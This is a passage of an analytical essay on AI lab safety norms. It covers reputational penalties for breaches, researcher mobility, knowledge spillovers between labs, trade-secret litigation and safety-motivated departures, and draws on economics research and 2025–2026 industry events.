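Fear of dismissal weakens deterrence most when a whole team knows about a breach. Suppose 30 people know, and a few sudden dismissals cut each person's chance of talking from 5% to 1%. The chance that news gets out then falls from 79% to 26%. If 80% of those who hear act on it and good standing is worth 9 in total, as in the earlier examples, the threat of losing that standing would deter breaches that gain up to about 5.7 before the dismissals, but only up to about 1.9 after them. When only three people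 know, the limit is about 1 even before the dismissals.

People don't really decide independently whether to talk. Members of an angry team may encourage each other, or each may wait for someone else to go first. Executives who share a secret have stronger reasons to keep it, because they may be personally to blame and often own a large part of the company. They can also give the staff who run the tests an innocent explanation for a change of schedule, so even the people closest to the breach don't recognise it.

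## Whether a bad reputation costs a lab or a researcher anything

News of a breach can deter labs and researchers only if some of those who hear it make the lab or person responsible worse off. The clearest public test so far came in July 2025, when safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, under their own names.

### The missing system card

xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025, without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

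Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the same complaint, while acknowledging that he worked at a competitor. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek usually publish such cards. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

xAI had accepted a version of this norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other labs in promising to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. The critics' side had an imperfect record too, since OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the cards for them. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

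Six weeks after the release, xAI published the documentation its critics had asked for. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the risk management framework from xAI (2025), which explains how the company handles dangerous capabilities, are both dated August 20. The card was xAI's first. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

Judging by the timing, the researchers' criticism probably hastened xAI's first card, but the company was under other pressure as well. Journalists were asking about the card, and an earlier version of Grok had just caused a scandal by praising Hitler. The European Union's first obligations for makers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2. California's frontier AI law is a less likely explanation for the August card, because the governor signed it only in September, but it may explain why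 xAI kept publishing. In December, xAI (2025) wrote that its new framework complied with that law, and the version that xAI (2026) issued the following June borrows terms from the European code of practice. xAI now has legal reasons to publish its safety framework, regardless of what staff at rival labs think.

Friendships between labs played no obvious part in this. Anyone could see that the card was missing, and Marks and Barak complained in public.

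Getting a lab to publish a document is also easier than getting it to publish a good one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the website LessWrong, argued that the company's August framework did very little to reduce risk. xAI wrote that the main purpose of its card for a later model, Grok 4.5, was to detail the model's capabilities.

### Reading reputation from recruitment

If researchers avoid labs that neglect safety, those labs should find it harder to hire and keep people. The figures seem to fit this, since Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades and, in Zeki's data, also hired the most people for each one who left.

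But safety is only one reason to choose a lab, along with pay, computing power and research freedom. According to Axios, some researchers also wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. Competitors' offers were changing too. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes share packages at Google and Meta that researchers could turn into cash, sometimes within months. Meta's offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more. With so few labs and so many things changing at once, staff moves would look much the same whether researchers cared a lot about safety or hardly at all.

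A bad reputation may also force a lab to pay recruits more, which these figures wouldn't show. Suppose a lab makes 100 job offers a year and 60 people accept. After a scandal, only 50 would accept at the old salary, so the lab offers each recruit an extra $100,000 a year to get 60 again. Each year's recruits then cost $6 million a year more. That is a real penalty, though a small one for a company that offers some researchers many millions of dollars.

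The scandal might instead change which people accept job offers from the lab. If 30 of the original 60 recruits cared strongly about safety and only 15 of the new 60 do, the lab has hired half as many of the people most likely to object to the next breach. It would become less careful even though it hired as many people as before.

Anthropic's experience in late 2026 could have been a useful test of whether a bad reputation harms a lab. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had largely avoided the public rebukes that former staff directed at OpenAI, until Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon also urged other AI researchers to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Anthropic's shares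 began trading about ten weeks later, so anyone who left after that might have done so because of safety concerns, new wealth or both.

A better test would measure how often candidates turned down a lab's offers just before and just after a specific revelation, and compare the change with that at other labs over the same months. Labs know their own acceptance rates but have little reason to publish them. SignalFire's retention figures also leave out xAI, the lab with the most visible breach.

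### A rival's warning

Researchers can also have bad reputations, but an accusation may count for little when it comes from a competitor, as one dispute shows. On January 14, 2026, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines announced that her co-founder Barret Zoph was leaving. Kahn and Goldman cite a report by the technology publication Core Memory that she told staff the company had fired him for "unethical conduct".

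Gizmodo reported that about an hour after Murati's announcement, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that OpenAI was hiring Zoph and two of his colleagues. Simo wrote that the move had been in the works for several weeks. In a staff memo reported by Bloomberg, she said that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo mentioned the allegation and added, "We do not share these concerns."

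Zoph and the two companies gave Fortune no comment on the record. *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, reports Zoph's account that Murati acted only after he had given notice. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the allegation has any basis.

The start-up was losing a founder and may have wanted the departure to look like its own decision, while the company hiring him had a reason to play down complaints. One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and suggested that Simo had also seen a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

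Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph left OpenAI again in June, and Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026) confirmed in August that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research. He had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines, and at Google for six years before that, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. OpenAI and Google could both judge him from their own experience. Their decisions to rehire him therefore don't show that they would ignore a warning about someone they had never employed.

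A referee's motive can greatly change how reliable a warning is. To illustrate with invented numbers, unrelated to this case, suppose one job candidate in ten has done something seriously wrong. A neutral referee warns against 60% of those candidates and 5% of the others, so 57% of its warnings are correct. A competitor that is losing the candidate warns against the same 60% of the guilty but 30% of the innocent, so only 18% of its warnings are correct. A lab desperate for talent might well hire the candidate despite the competitor's warning.

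Criticism of a rival lab is more credible when it comes from someone who also criticises their own. Marks, who had called xAI reckless, also publicly agreed with some of Coxon's criticism of Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss his earlier comments as an attack on a competitor.

### Financial advisers with a record

No one has measured what happens to AI researchers after misconduct, but economists have done so for financial advisers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) followed about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015, whose customer complaints and disciplinary actions are listed in a public database. They counted only the more serious entries, such as criminal convictions, regulators' final rulings and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. By that standard, about 7% of advisers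 had a record of misconduct.

| In the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry, among those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry, among all advisers | 27% | 9% |

Individual firms were fairly strict, but the industry was much less so. Nearly three-quarters of the advisers with new misconduct still worked in the industry a year later. The economists found similar patterns when they compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. Re-employment prospects also looked similar for advisers whose firms had closed, all of whom needed new jobs whatever their record.

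The advisers who found new jobs went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed about 25% fewer advisers than the firms joined by others who had left the same employer at the same time. Their new firms also had more advisers with records of misconduct, and such firms were less likely to dismiss people for new offences. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". It may harm customers, since advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence.

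AI labs could sort people in the same way. If a careful lab dismisses someone for faking test results and a less careful one hires him, the first lab has protected itself but the public is no safer. The second lab may even become worse, because it gains people who tolerate shortcuts and loses those who would object.

Several differences suggest that AI researchers would suffer less than the advisers did. They have no public disciplinary record, so a new employer must rely on references and rumour. A well-known researcher might also move to another leading lab rather than a smaller, poorer firm. Misconduct also costs a financial firm money directly (the median settlement is $40,000), whereas a lab may profit when an engineer cuts a test short. Her managers may have asked her to do it, and would then be unlikely to dismiss her.

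The advisers, however, could choose among more than 4,000 firms, while only a handful of labs do frontier research, so a researcher would have few places left to go if most of them refused to hire him. For that to happen, those labs would have to believe the same story about him and turn down someone a competitor might hire the next day.

### Why a lab's name outlasts its staff

Companies can keep a good or bad reputation long after the people who earned it have left. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains this with a model of a firm whose customers can see the average quality of its past products but not who made each one. Customers pay more if they expect good quality, and the workers share the proceeds. Some workers always take care, some never do, and the rest take care only if it benefits them. The firm dismisses anyone it catches doing bad work.

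Let *p* be a worker's pay in each period, *G* what it costs her in effort to work carefully, and *x* the chance in each period that the firm catches a careless worker. If she gives the next period a weight of δ, careful work benefits her when

*G* ≤ *p*·δ*x*/(1 − δ + δ*x*).

This simplifies Tirole's condition by assuming the same chance of being caught in every period after the first lapse. With δ at 0.9 and *x* at 0.1, she will accept a cost of up to 47% of her pay. That limit is 4.7 at a firm whose good reputation lets it pay 10, and 2.8 at a firm with a bad reputation that pays only 6. If careful work costs her 4, she will do it only at the first firm. Each firm's reputation is then self-fulfilling, because the same kind of worker behaves as that firm's customers expect.

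A single bad period can have lasting effects. In Tirole's model, people who have cut corners keep doing so because their records are already damaged. Outsiders can't tell these people from newcomers, so outsiders distrust everyone. A newcomer who would have to work carefully for years without credit may not bother. The published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), describes newcomers as suffering from an "original sin of their elders". Tirole also gives an example in which a brief crackdown has no lasting benefit, because trust returns only after a long run of good behaviour.

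Turnover weakens the fear of dismissal. If the worker has a 25% chance of leaving in each period, δ again falls to 0.675 and the limit at the high-paying firm drops from 4.7 to 1.7, so the worker there stops taking care.

Turnover also removes the people who caused the bad reputation. If a lab loses 10% of its staff a year, half of those present at a breach will have left after between six and seven years. At 25% a year, it takes less than two and a half years. If a lab doubles in size every year, the people present at the breach make up at most a quarter of its staff after two years.

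Tirole concludes that a firm with a ruined reputation may be able to recover only by dismissing nearly everyone, including honest employees. AI researchers can also leave and found a new lab. The new lab doesn't inherit the old one's bad reputation, though the founders bring their own reputations with them.

The theory fits AI labs imperfectly. Tirole assumes that no other firm rehires the workers a firm dismisses, but other firms do rehire dismissed financial advisers. He also assumes that customers pay more for the quality that the reputation concerns, whereas a lab's customers pay mostly for capable and reliable models. A lab may therefore have a strong reason to protect its reputation for good products but a much weaker reason to protect its reputation for careful testing.

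### The breaches that have been punished

Labs have responded to criticism most readily when the breach was easy to see and easy to fix. After Grok 4's release, Marks and others pointed out that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI changed the model's instructions within about a week. OpenAI now publishes its full whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that it did so only after journalists exposed the non-disparagement terms.

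Business partners have reacted mildly to safety problems. Microsoft offered Grok 4 even though its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offers in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content. It discloses these findings to customers on its *Grok 4* page.

These penalties were too light to deter a lab from breaking a norm when it had much to gain. xAI got some weeks of bad publicity and had to write a model card and a framework, but it kept whatever it had gained by launching Grok 4 without them. Coxon left a lab over safety, and Anthropic's founders reportedly did too, but there is no clear public evidence that such departures slowed a lab's hiring or delayed a model.

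The heaviest known penalties for individuals, OpenAI's disputed dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, came from their employer rather than from disapproving peers. There seems to be no public case of a frontier lab dismissing someone, or rival labs refusing to hire someone, for careless safety testing.

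## How much capability moves when people move

Frontier labs offer some researchers many millions of dollars, so they evidently expect to gain a lot by hiring them. Part of what they pay for is talent, which would be just as useful if it came from a university. The pessimistic view concerns the know-how that a researcher picked up at a rival. Labs don't reveal how much of this know-how they gain, but patents provide some evidence of how much engineers in older industries took with them when they changed employers.

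### Following engineers through their patents

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on. If a company cites a rival's patents more often after hiring one of the rival's engineers, the engineer may have brought some of the rival's knowledge along. In 1999, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut studied patent holders in the semiconductor industry. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away, according to *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003). This fits the idea that knowledge travels with people but doesn't prove it, because neighbouring firms that work on similar problems have reason both to hire from one another and to cite one another.

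Song and colleagues followed individual engineers instead. They searched semiconductor patents for people who had filed first for an American firm and later for a Korean or Taiwanese one, and found 28 after discarding doubtful matches. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations, 8.4% of them to the engineer's old employer. To estimate how often the old employer would be cited by chance, the researchers paired each cited patent with an uncited one of the same technical class and about the same age. Only 3.5% of the uncited patents belonged to the old employer, so the engineers cited its patents about 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. They didn't cite patents from the region they had left significantly more often than chance would predict.

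The researchers also interviewed people in both industries. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, American and Japanese competitors predicted that it could not make a 64K chip within three years. Samsung licensed a design from Micron, an American start-up that needed money but was reluctant to share important know-how. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced Korean engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms. The laboratory mastered the 64K chip in six months, and ten months later it had its own design for the next generation, reportedly better than the one licensed from Micron. Some Korean companies paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their own chief executives.

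Hiring was only one reason Samsung caught up. Samsung spent 12.6% of its sales on research in 1987, and Korean chip firms signed 101 licensing agreements between 1983 and 1988. Still, its managers plainly thought individuals mattered. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman appealed to the president of Korea, who got both to go back.

### What a recruit adds

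Counting citations only after a move probably exaggerates the effect of hiring. A company may recruit an engineer because it already plans to work in her field, and would have used her inventions more anyway. Singh and Agrawal (2010) found signs of this in *Recruiting for Ideas*. Companies cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before hiring them, so the researchers compared the change in citations after the move with the change for similar patents by other inventors.

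On average, hiring an inventor raised a company's use of her earlier inventions by about 202%, but from a very low base. The company's citations of each patent rose from 0.014 per year to about 0.040. For a recruit with ten patents, that means one citation every two and a half years instead of one every seven.

The recruit herself accounted for almost half of the increase, by building on her own work. Inventors who hadn't collaborated with her accounted for only a third. The recruit's share stayed large for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as her colleagues learned from her.

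An AI lab might benefit from a recruit even if her colleagues learn little from her. If she fixes a fault in how the lab trains its models, every later model is better, whether or not anyone else understands the fix. But the lab may struggle to build on her work if she leaves again, as several well-known researchers have done within a year or so of joining.

Some recruits bring more knowledge than others. *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by Song and colleagues, studied the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when their expertise was far from the new employer's own, when they worked outside its core business, and when the employer was less attached to its established approach. Frontier labs train broadly similar models, so on this evidence a language-model specialist who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic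 might transfer less than John Jumper, who worked on proteins at DeepMind. However, patent citations don't measure the value of knowledge, and a small improvement to a lab's main product may be worth more than a new field of research.

### What flows back

The company that loses an engineer can learn something too. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) used patent citations to estimate that about 50% more knowledge flows back to the place an inventor has left than if the inventor had never lived there. They attributed much of this to personal relationships that colleagues kept up after they stopped working together. In *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) found that semiconductor firms that lost engineers went on to cite the firms that had hired those engineers.

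Friendships can therefore carry know-how between AI labs long after someone has changed jobs. If researchers leave the leading lab for one that is well behind, the leader probably gives away more than it gets back. If each lab is ahead in something, the exchange could speed both up without changing the gap between them, which would leave less time for safety work.

Agrawal and colleagues found that the backflow was nearly twice as large between fields as within a field, presumably because people in the same field already learn of one another's work through papers and meetings. Frontier researchers are mostly in one field, but they often don't publish their most valuable results, so a former colleague may be more useful to them than to inventors in a field where everyone publishes.

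These studies all measure published knowledge. An engineer who cites an old employer's patent might be remembering a document that a competitor could have found in a library. Patent examiners also add many of the citations. Tacit knowledge leaves hardly any trace in patents, so the studies could miss much of what matters most to an AI lab.

### Hiring AI workers

There is some direct evidence about AI jobs, though it comes from ordinary companies. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records to trace AI workers who joined 3,502 publicly traded American companies between 2010 and 2023. For each company, they calculated the share of workers in AI jobs at the firms it recruited from. They tested whether companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms sold more, after accounting for their own staff, capital and materials.

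A company's sales were only about 0.35% higher if the firms it recruited from had twice as large a share of AI workers. Wang and colleagues consider this a large difference because AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. They calculate that, relative to the number of workers involved, the benefit is two to three times as large as that from hiring other information-technology staff.

A successful company may find it easier to recruit from the best AI employers. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce noncompetes, which affect how easily people can change jobs but should not directly affect the hiring company's sales. The results pointed in the same direction.

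Companies gained mainly by hiring from firms that ran many experiments or had a flat hierarchy. Wang and colleagues argue that people learn more widely useful skills at such firms. But they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of hierarchy levels, with levels capped at 12. A firm with 12,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 1,000, whereas a start-up with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. Because the measure may partly reflect firm size, the finding doesn't establish that recruits from small, informal AI labs bring more capability with them.

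### Copying without a recruit

A rival can learn a lot without hiring anyone. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by copying them. The possible routes it lists include gossip among researchers, job moves, and working out a method from public information.

Within seven months of AlphaFold2's release, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, although DeepMind had described its design only in outline. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power. The outline was enough for them to reach most of AlphaFold2's accuracy, though the missing details may explain some of the remaining gap.

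OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning model", a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several labs released reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power to train them. Epoch AI also reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put Anthropic more than two weeks behind.

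It is hard to tell how Anthropic was so quick. It had hired many people from OpenAI, and some of them may have known what OpenAI was working on. Its researchers may also have been developing something similar, or they may have needed only the news that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares the last possibility to the four-minute mile, because a lab that knows a goal is reachable will put more effort into reaching it.

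Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (short fragments of text) this way. Researchers have transferred much of a reasoning model's ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that the technique can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold. But much smaller models lose a good deal of the ability, and a lab still needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to build a strong reasoning model.

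The table below is a rough judgement of what each route provides.

| Route | What a rival gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods that worked | Failed attempts and details that the lab held back |
| Open models, which anyone can download | A working model to study and build on | Usually the training data and much of the process |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | The methods that produced them |
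| News that something is possible | A reason to invest in it | Any idea of how to do it |
| A recruit or a talkative friend | Knowledge of what failed, what worked and what the lab will try next | The old lab's computing power and the rest of its team |

A recruit's knowledge is most useful when combined with other routes, such as published papers. A paper describes a method, and someone who has used the method can explain which parts matter. But those routes would remain open even if nobody changed jobs, so it would be wrong to blame job moves every time a rival catches up.

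### What copying is worth to labs of different sizes

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese lab, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't saved them much research.

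Copying helps rich labs as well as poorer ones, since rich labs also read poorer labs' papers and hire their staff, and can usually pay them more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

Epoch AI offers these views tentatively, and they concern labs that are short of computing power. The same leak could matter far more among labs with similar amounts of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab's "effective" computing power, which is its computing power multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses it, grows tenfold each year. An advantage of a factor *f* then gives a lead of 12 × log₁₀ *f* months. A secret method that doubles efficiency gives a lead of 3.6 months, and ten times as much computing power gives a lead of 12 months.

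If two labs have equal computing power and only one has the secret method, it leads by 3.6 months, and it loses that whole lead when the other hires someone who knows the method. If the leader also has ten times as much computing power, the same hire reduces its lead from 15.6 months to 12. In either case, the hire matters only until the rival would have found the method on its own.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are much closer to one another in computing power than MiniMax is to any of them, and people often move between them. Epoch AI notes that spillovers between nearby labs probably favour those in the San Francisco Bay Area. Job moves may therefore do little to help distant labs catch up, but still narrow the gaps between the leading labs.

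### Computing power or better methods

The effect of a leak also depends on how much of a lab's advantage comes from methods, since a recruit can't bring a data centre. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

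log-odds of a model's score = constant + *b* × log(training computing power) + release period + developer + remainder.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The release-period term measures improvements in methods that helped everyone, and the developer term measures any lasting advantage one company had over others with the same computing power. The remainder is specific to each model.

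By this method, computing power accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Better shared methods raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power would, but the computing power of the top models grew about 5,000-fold. In the fitted equation, multiplying computing power by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scored 20% would therefore reach about 33% with the better shared methods alone, and about 82% with the extra computing power alone.

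Mertens and colleagues did find that company secrets had an effect, particularly in smaller models. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. If teams at the same company can differ this much in how good their methods are, what a recruit brings depends heavily on which team she left.

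Better methods can account for most of the labs' growth even if computing power explains most of the differences between them. Suppose two labs start level, and over a year both learn methods that make them ten times as efficient. One lab also triples its computing power, while the other increases it by half. Their effective computing power grows 30-fold and 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 68% of the first lab's growth and 85% of the second's. Yet the first lab's twofold advantage comes entirely from computing power, because both labs gained equally from better methods.

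However, Mertens and colleagues also attributed most of the frontier's growth over time to computing power. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period they studied, so any figure for its computing power is an estimate. If that estimate is too high, they attributed some gains to computing power that came from better methods. Their data end in March 2025, and the balance between computing power and methods may have shifted since then.

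Their figures also don't show how methods came to be shared. If a lab's secret reaches its rivals within a few months because they hire its staff, it would tend to appear in the equation as shared progress, just as if the lab had published a paper. In the example of the two labs, the second might have learned methods worth only a fivefold gain without job moves. The first lab's advantage would then have been fourfold instead of twofold. Job moves would have removed half of its lead (again in logarithms), but anyone comparing the two labs afterwards would see only a difference in computing power. A small "secret sauce" at the frontier could mean that secrets don't matter much there, or that labs can't keep them.

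### Isolating the part due to people

Researchers could apply Singh and Agrawal's method to AI labs by measuring how efficiently a lab trains its models before and after it hires a group of people from a rival, and comparing the change with that at labs that made no such hires. Meta's 2025 hiring spree is a natural case to study because Meta recruited so many people at once. But researchers would need to know how much computing power each lab used. Labs also often recruit people for work they have already decided to expand, so an improvement might not be due to the hires.

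DeepMind's reported noncompetes could help with that problem. If they delay a researcher's start at a rival by six to 12 months, the rival chooses him long before it can use what he knows. An improvement that began soon after he accepted the offer would suggest that it came from the rival's own plans, while one that began soon after he arrived would suggest that he contributed to it. However, his knowledge may be out of date by the time he starts, so a weak effect in these cases wouldn't show that recruits who move immediately bring little.

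The most convincing evidence would show how quickly particular methods spread. Suppose a lab developed a training technique in January and never published it. If rivals that hired someone from the team adopted it by April, and similar rivals that hired nobody from the team took until October, the recruits probably saved their new employers about six months. Labs have the internal records to make such comparisons, but it is not in their interest to publish evidence that they used a competitor's secrets. A lawsuit could force them to disclose some of it.

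### Trade secrets in court

xAI tried to bring such a case against OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of recruiting several of its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit but allowed xAI to try again. As Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". It had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time.

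xAI then asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused in March, on the grounds that it should have investigated properly before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

The amended complaint focused on one former xAI engineer. Lin dismissed it on June 15, and this time she did not let xAI amend it again. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin thought xAI had equated asking a candidate about earlier work with encouraging him to reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew the former xAI engineer might have disclosed anything confidential.

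Lin ruled on whether xAI had alleged enough to make OpenAI liable. She didn't decide whether any know-how had reached OpenAI, so the dismissal is not evidence that none did. It does suggest that a lab will find it hard to win such a case without evidence of what the rival did, such as a request for particular files. Similarly, the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Singh and Agrawal quote, thought in 1962 that legal rights could be "only a partial barrier" to the spread of information through job moves, because it is hard to define exactly what one item of information is.

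An interviewer can learn a good deal by asking about a candidate's past work, without asking for a secret. If three candidates from one lab all say they spent the past year on the same problem, the interviewer knows what the lab considers important, even if none of them explains how to solve it and none is hired.

Apple also sued OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI denies Apple's allegations, and the filing of a suit doesn't show that any know-how changed hands.

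## Whether moves and shared ties strengthen or weaken loyalty to safety norms

A researcher who changes labs takes her convictions with her as well as her know-how. If she left because her old lab skimped on testing, she put a safety norm ahead of loyalty to her employer. The pessimistic view that people who expect to move on have little reason to follow any one lab's rules may be true of rules they follow only to please an employer, but it needn't be true of a standard they expect every lab to meet.

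The sociologist Alvin Gouldner drew a similar distinction in *Cosmopolitans and Locals* (1957), a study of staff at a small American college. "Locals" were attached to the college, while "cosmopolitans" were less loyal to it and cared more about their specialism and what colleagues elsewhere thought of them. A cosmopolitan AI researcher might find it easier to defy a manager who wants to skip a test, but only if the people across the industry whose respect she wants care about testing.

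A resignation alone doesn't show which loyalty motivated it, because someone who leaves on principle and someone who leaves for money may join the same competitor. Better evidence comes from what people said when they left, what they gave up and what they did next.

### Founding a rival

Dario Amodei has explained several times why he and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that a group working on OpenAI's early language models came to believe that models would keep improving as labs used more computing power. The group also believed that scale alone would not give a model good values, so labs needed to work on safety too.

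On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, Amodei denied that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell its models, which he had helped with. He said the issue was how to do such things carefully and in a way that people could trust. He had concluded that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". Amodei now runs a competitor and recruits partly on its reputation for safety, so he has an interest in this account, but it doesn't flatter him much, since he admits that he gave up trying to persuade OpenAI.

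His story closely fits a theory that the economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson set out in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2010). In their model, people at a firm have different, imperfect information about which strategy is best and can't fully share it. Someone who becomes convinced that the firm is making a mistake but can't change its strategy may leave to pursue the rejected one. The theory helps explain why firms produce more spin-offs after a change of ownership or leadership, when disagreements about strategy are more likely.

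Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strategy would be worth 100 if it worked and a new company would cost 40 to set up. Managers who give the strategy a 30% chance expect to lose 10 by trying it. A researcher who gives it a 60% chance expects to gain 20, so she leaves, and this can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest.

The same theory predicts that people who find a lab too cautious will also leave and found companies. Spin-offs spread whatever convictions the parent lab rejects, so they spread safety norms only when their founders care about safety, as Anthropic's apparently did.

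A safety-minded spin-off can influence its rivals by example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid looking worse. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation probably played a part, but so did other pressures. The organisation now called METR had been promoting such frameworks to several labs, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

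Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, has also added to the competition between labs. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Competition later weakened Anthropic's own safety rules. In February 2026, Time reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead.

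Armstrong and colleagues' racing model gives a rough estimate of how much an extra competitor raises the risk of disaster. When two bitter rivals (an enmity of 1) know each other's capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. The risk would stay the same only if the third team's arrival also lowered enmity to about 0.7.

A spin-off could reduce hostility between labs, because its founders have friends at the old lab, but former colleagues who parted over a disagreement may trust each other less than strangers do. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that Anthropic sometimes had "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which could help justify pushing ahead.

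The harm from adding Anthropic as a competitor depends on how much competition OpenAI would have faced without it. If Google or Meta would have pressed OpenAI just as hard, Anthropic's founding did little to speed up the race, and its example to other labs was a benefit with little harm to offset it. If OpenAI would otherwise have had a long lead, the founders gave up a chance that OpenAI would use that lead for safety, though they left because they doubted its judgement.

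### Safety staff who change labs

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a clear case of someone changing employers while staying committed to a safety norm. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month to lead similar research. OpenAI broke up the team, and John Schulman, who took over its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left for Anthropic in August. Schulman said that he wanted to focus more on alignment and that OpenAI had not failed to support it.

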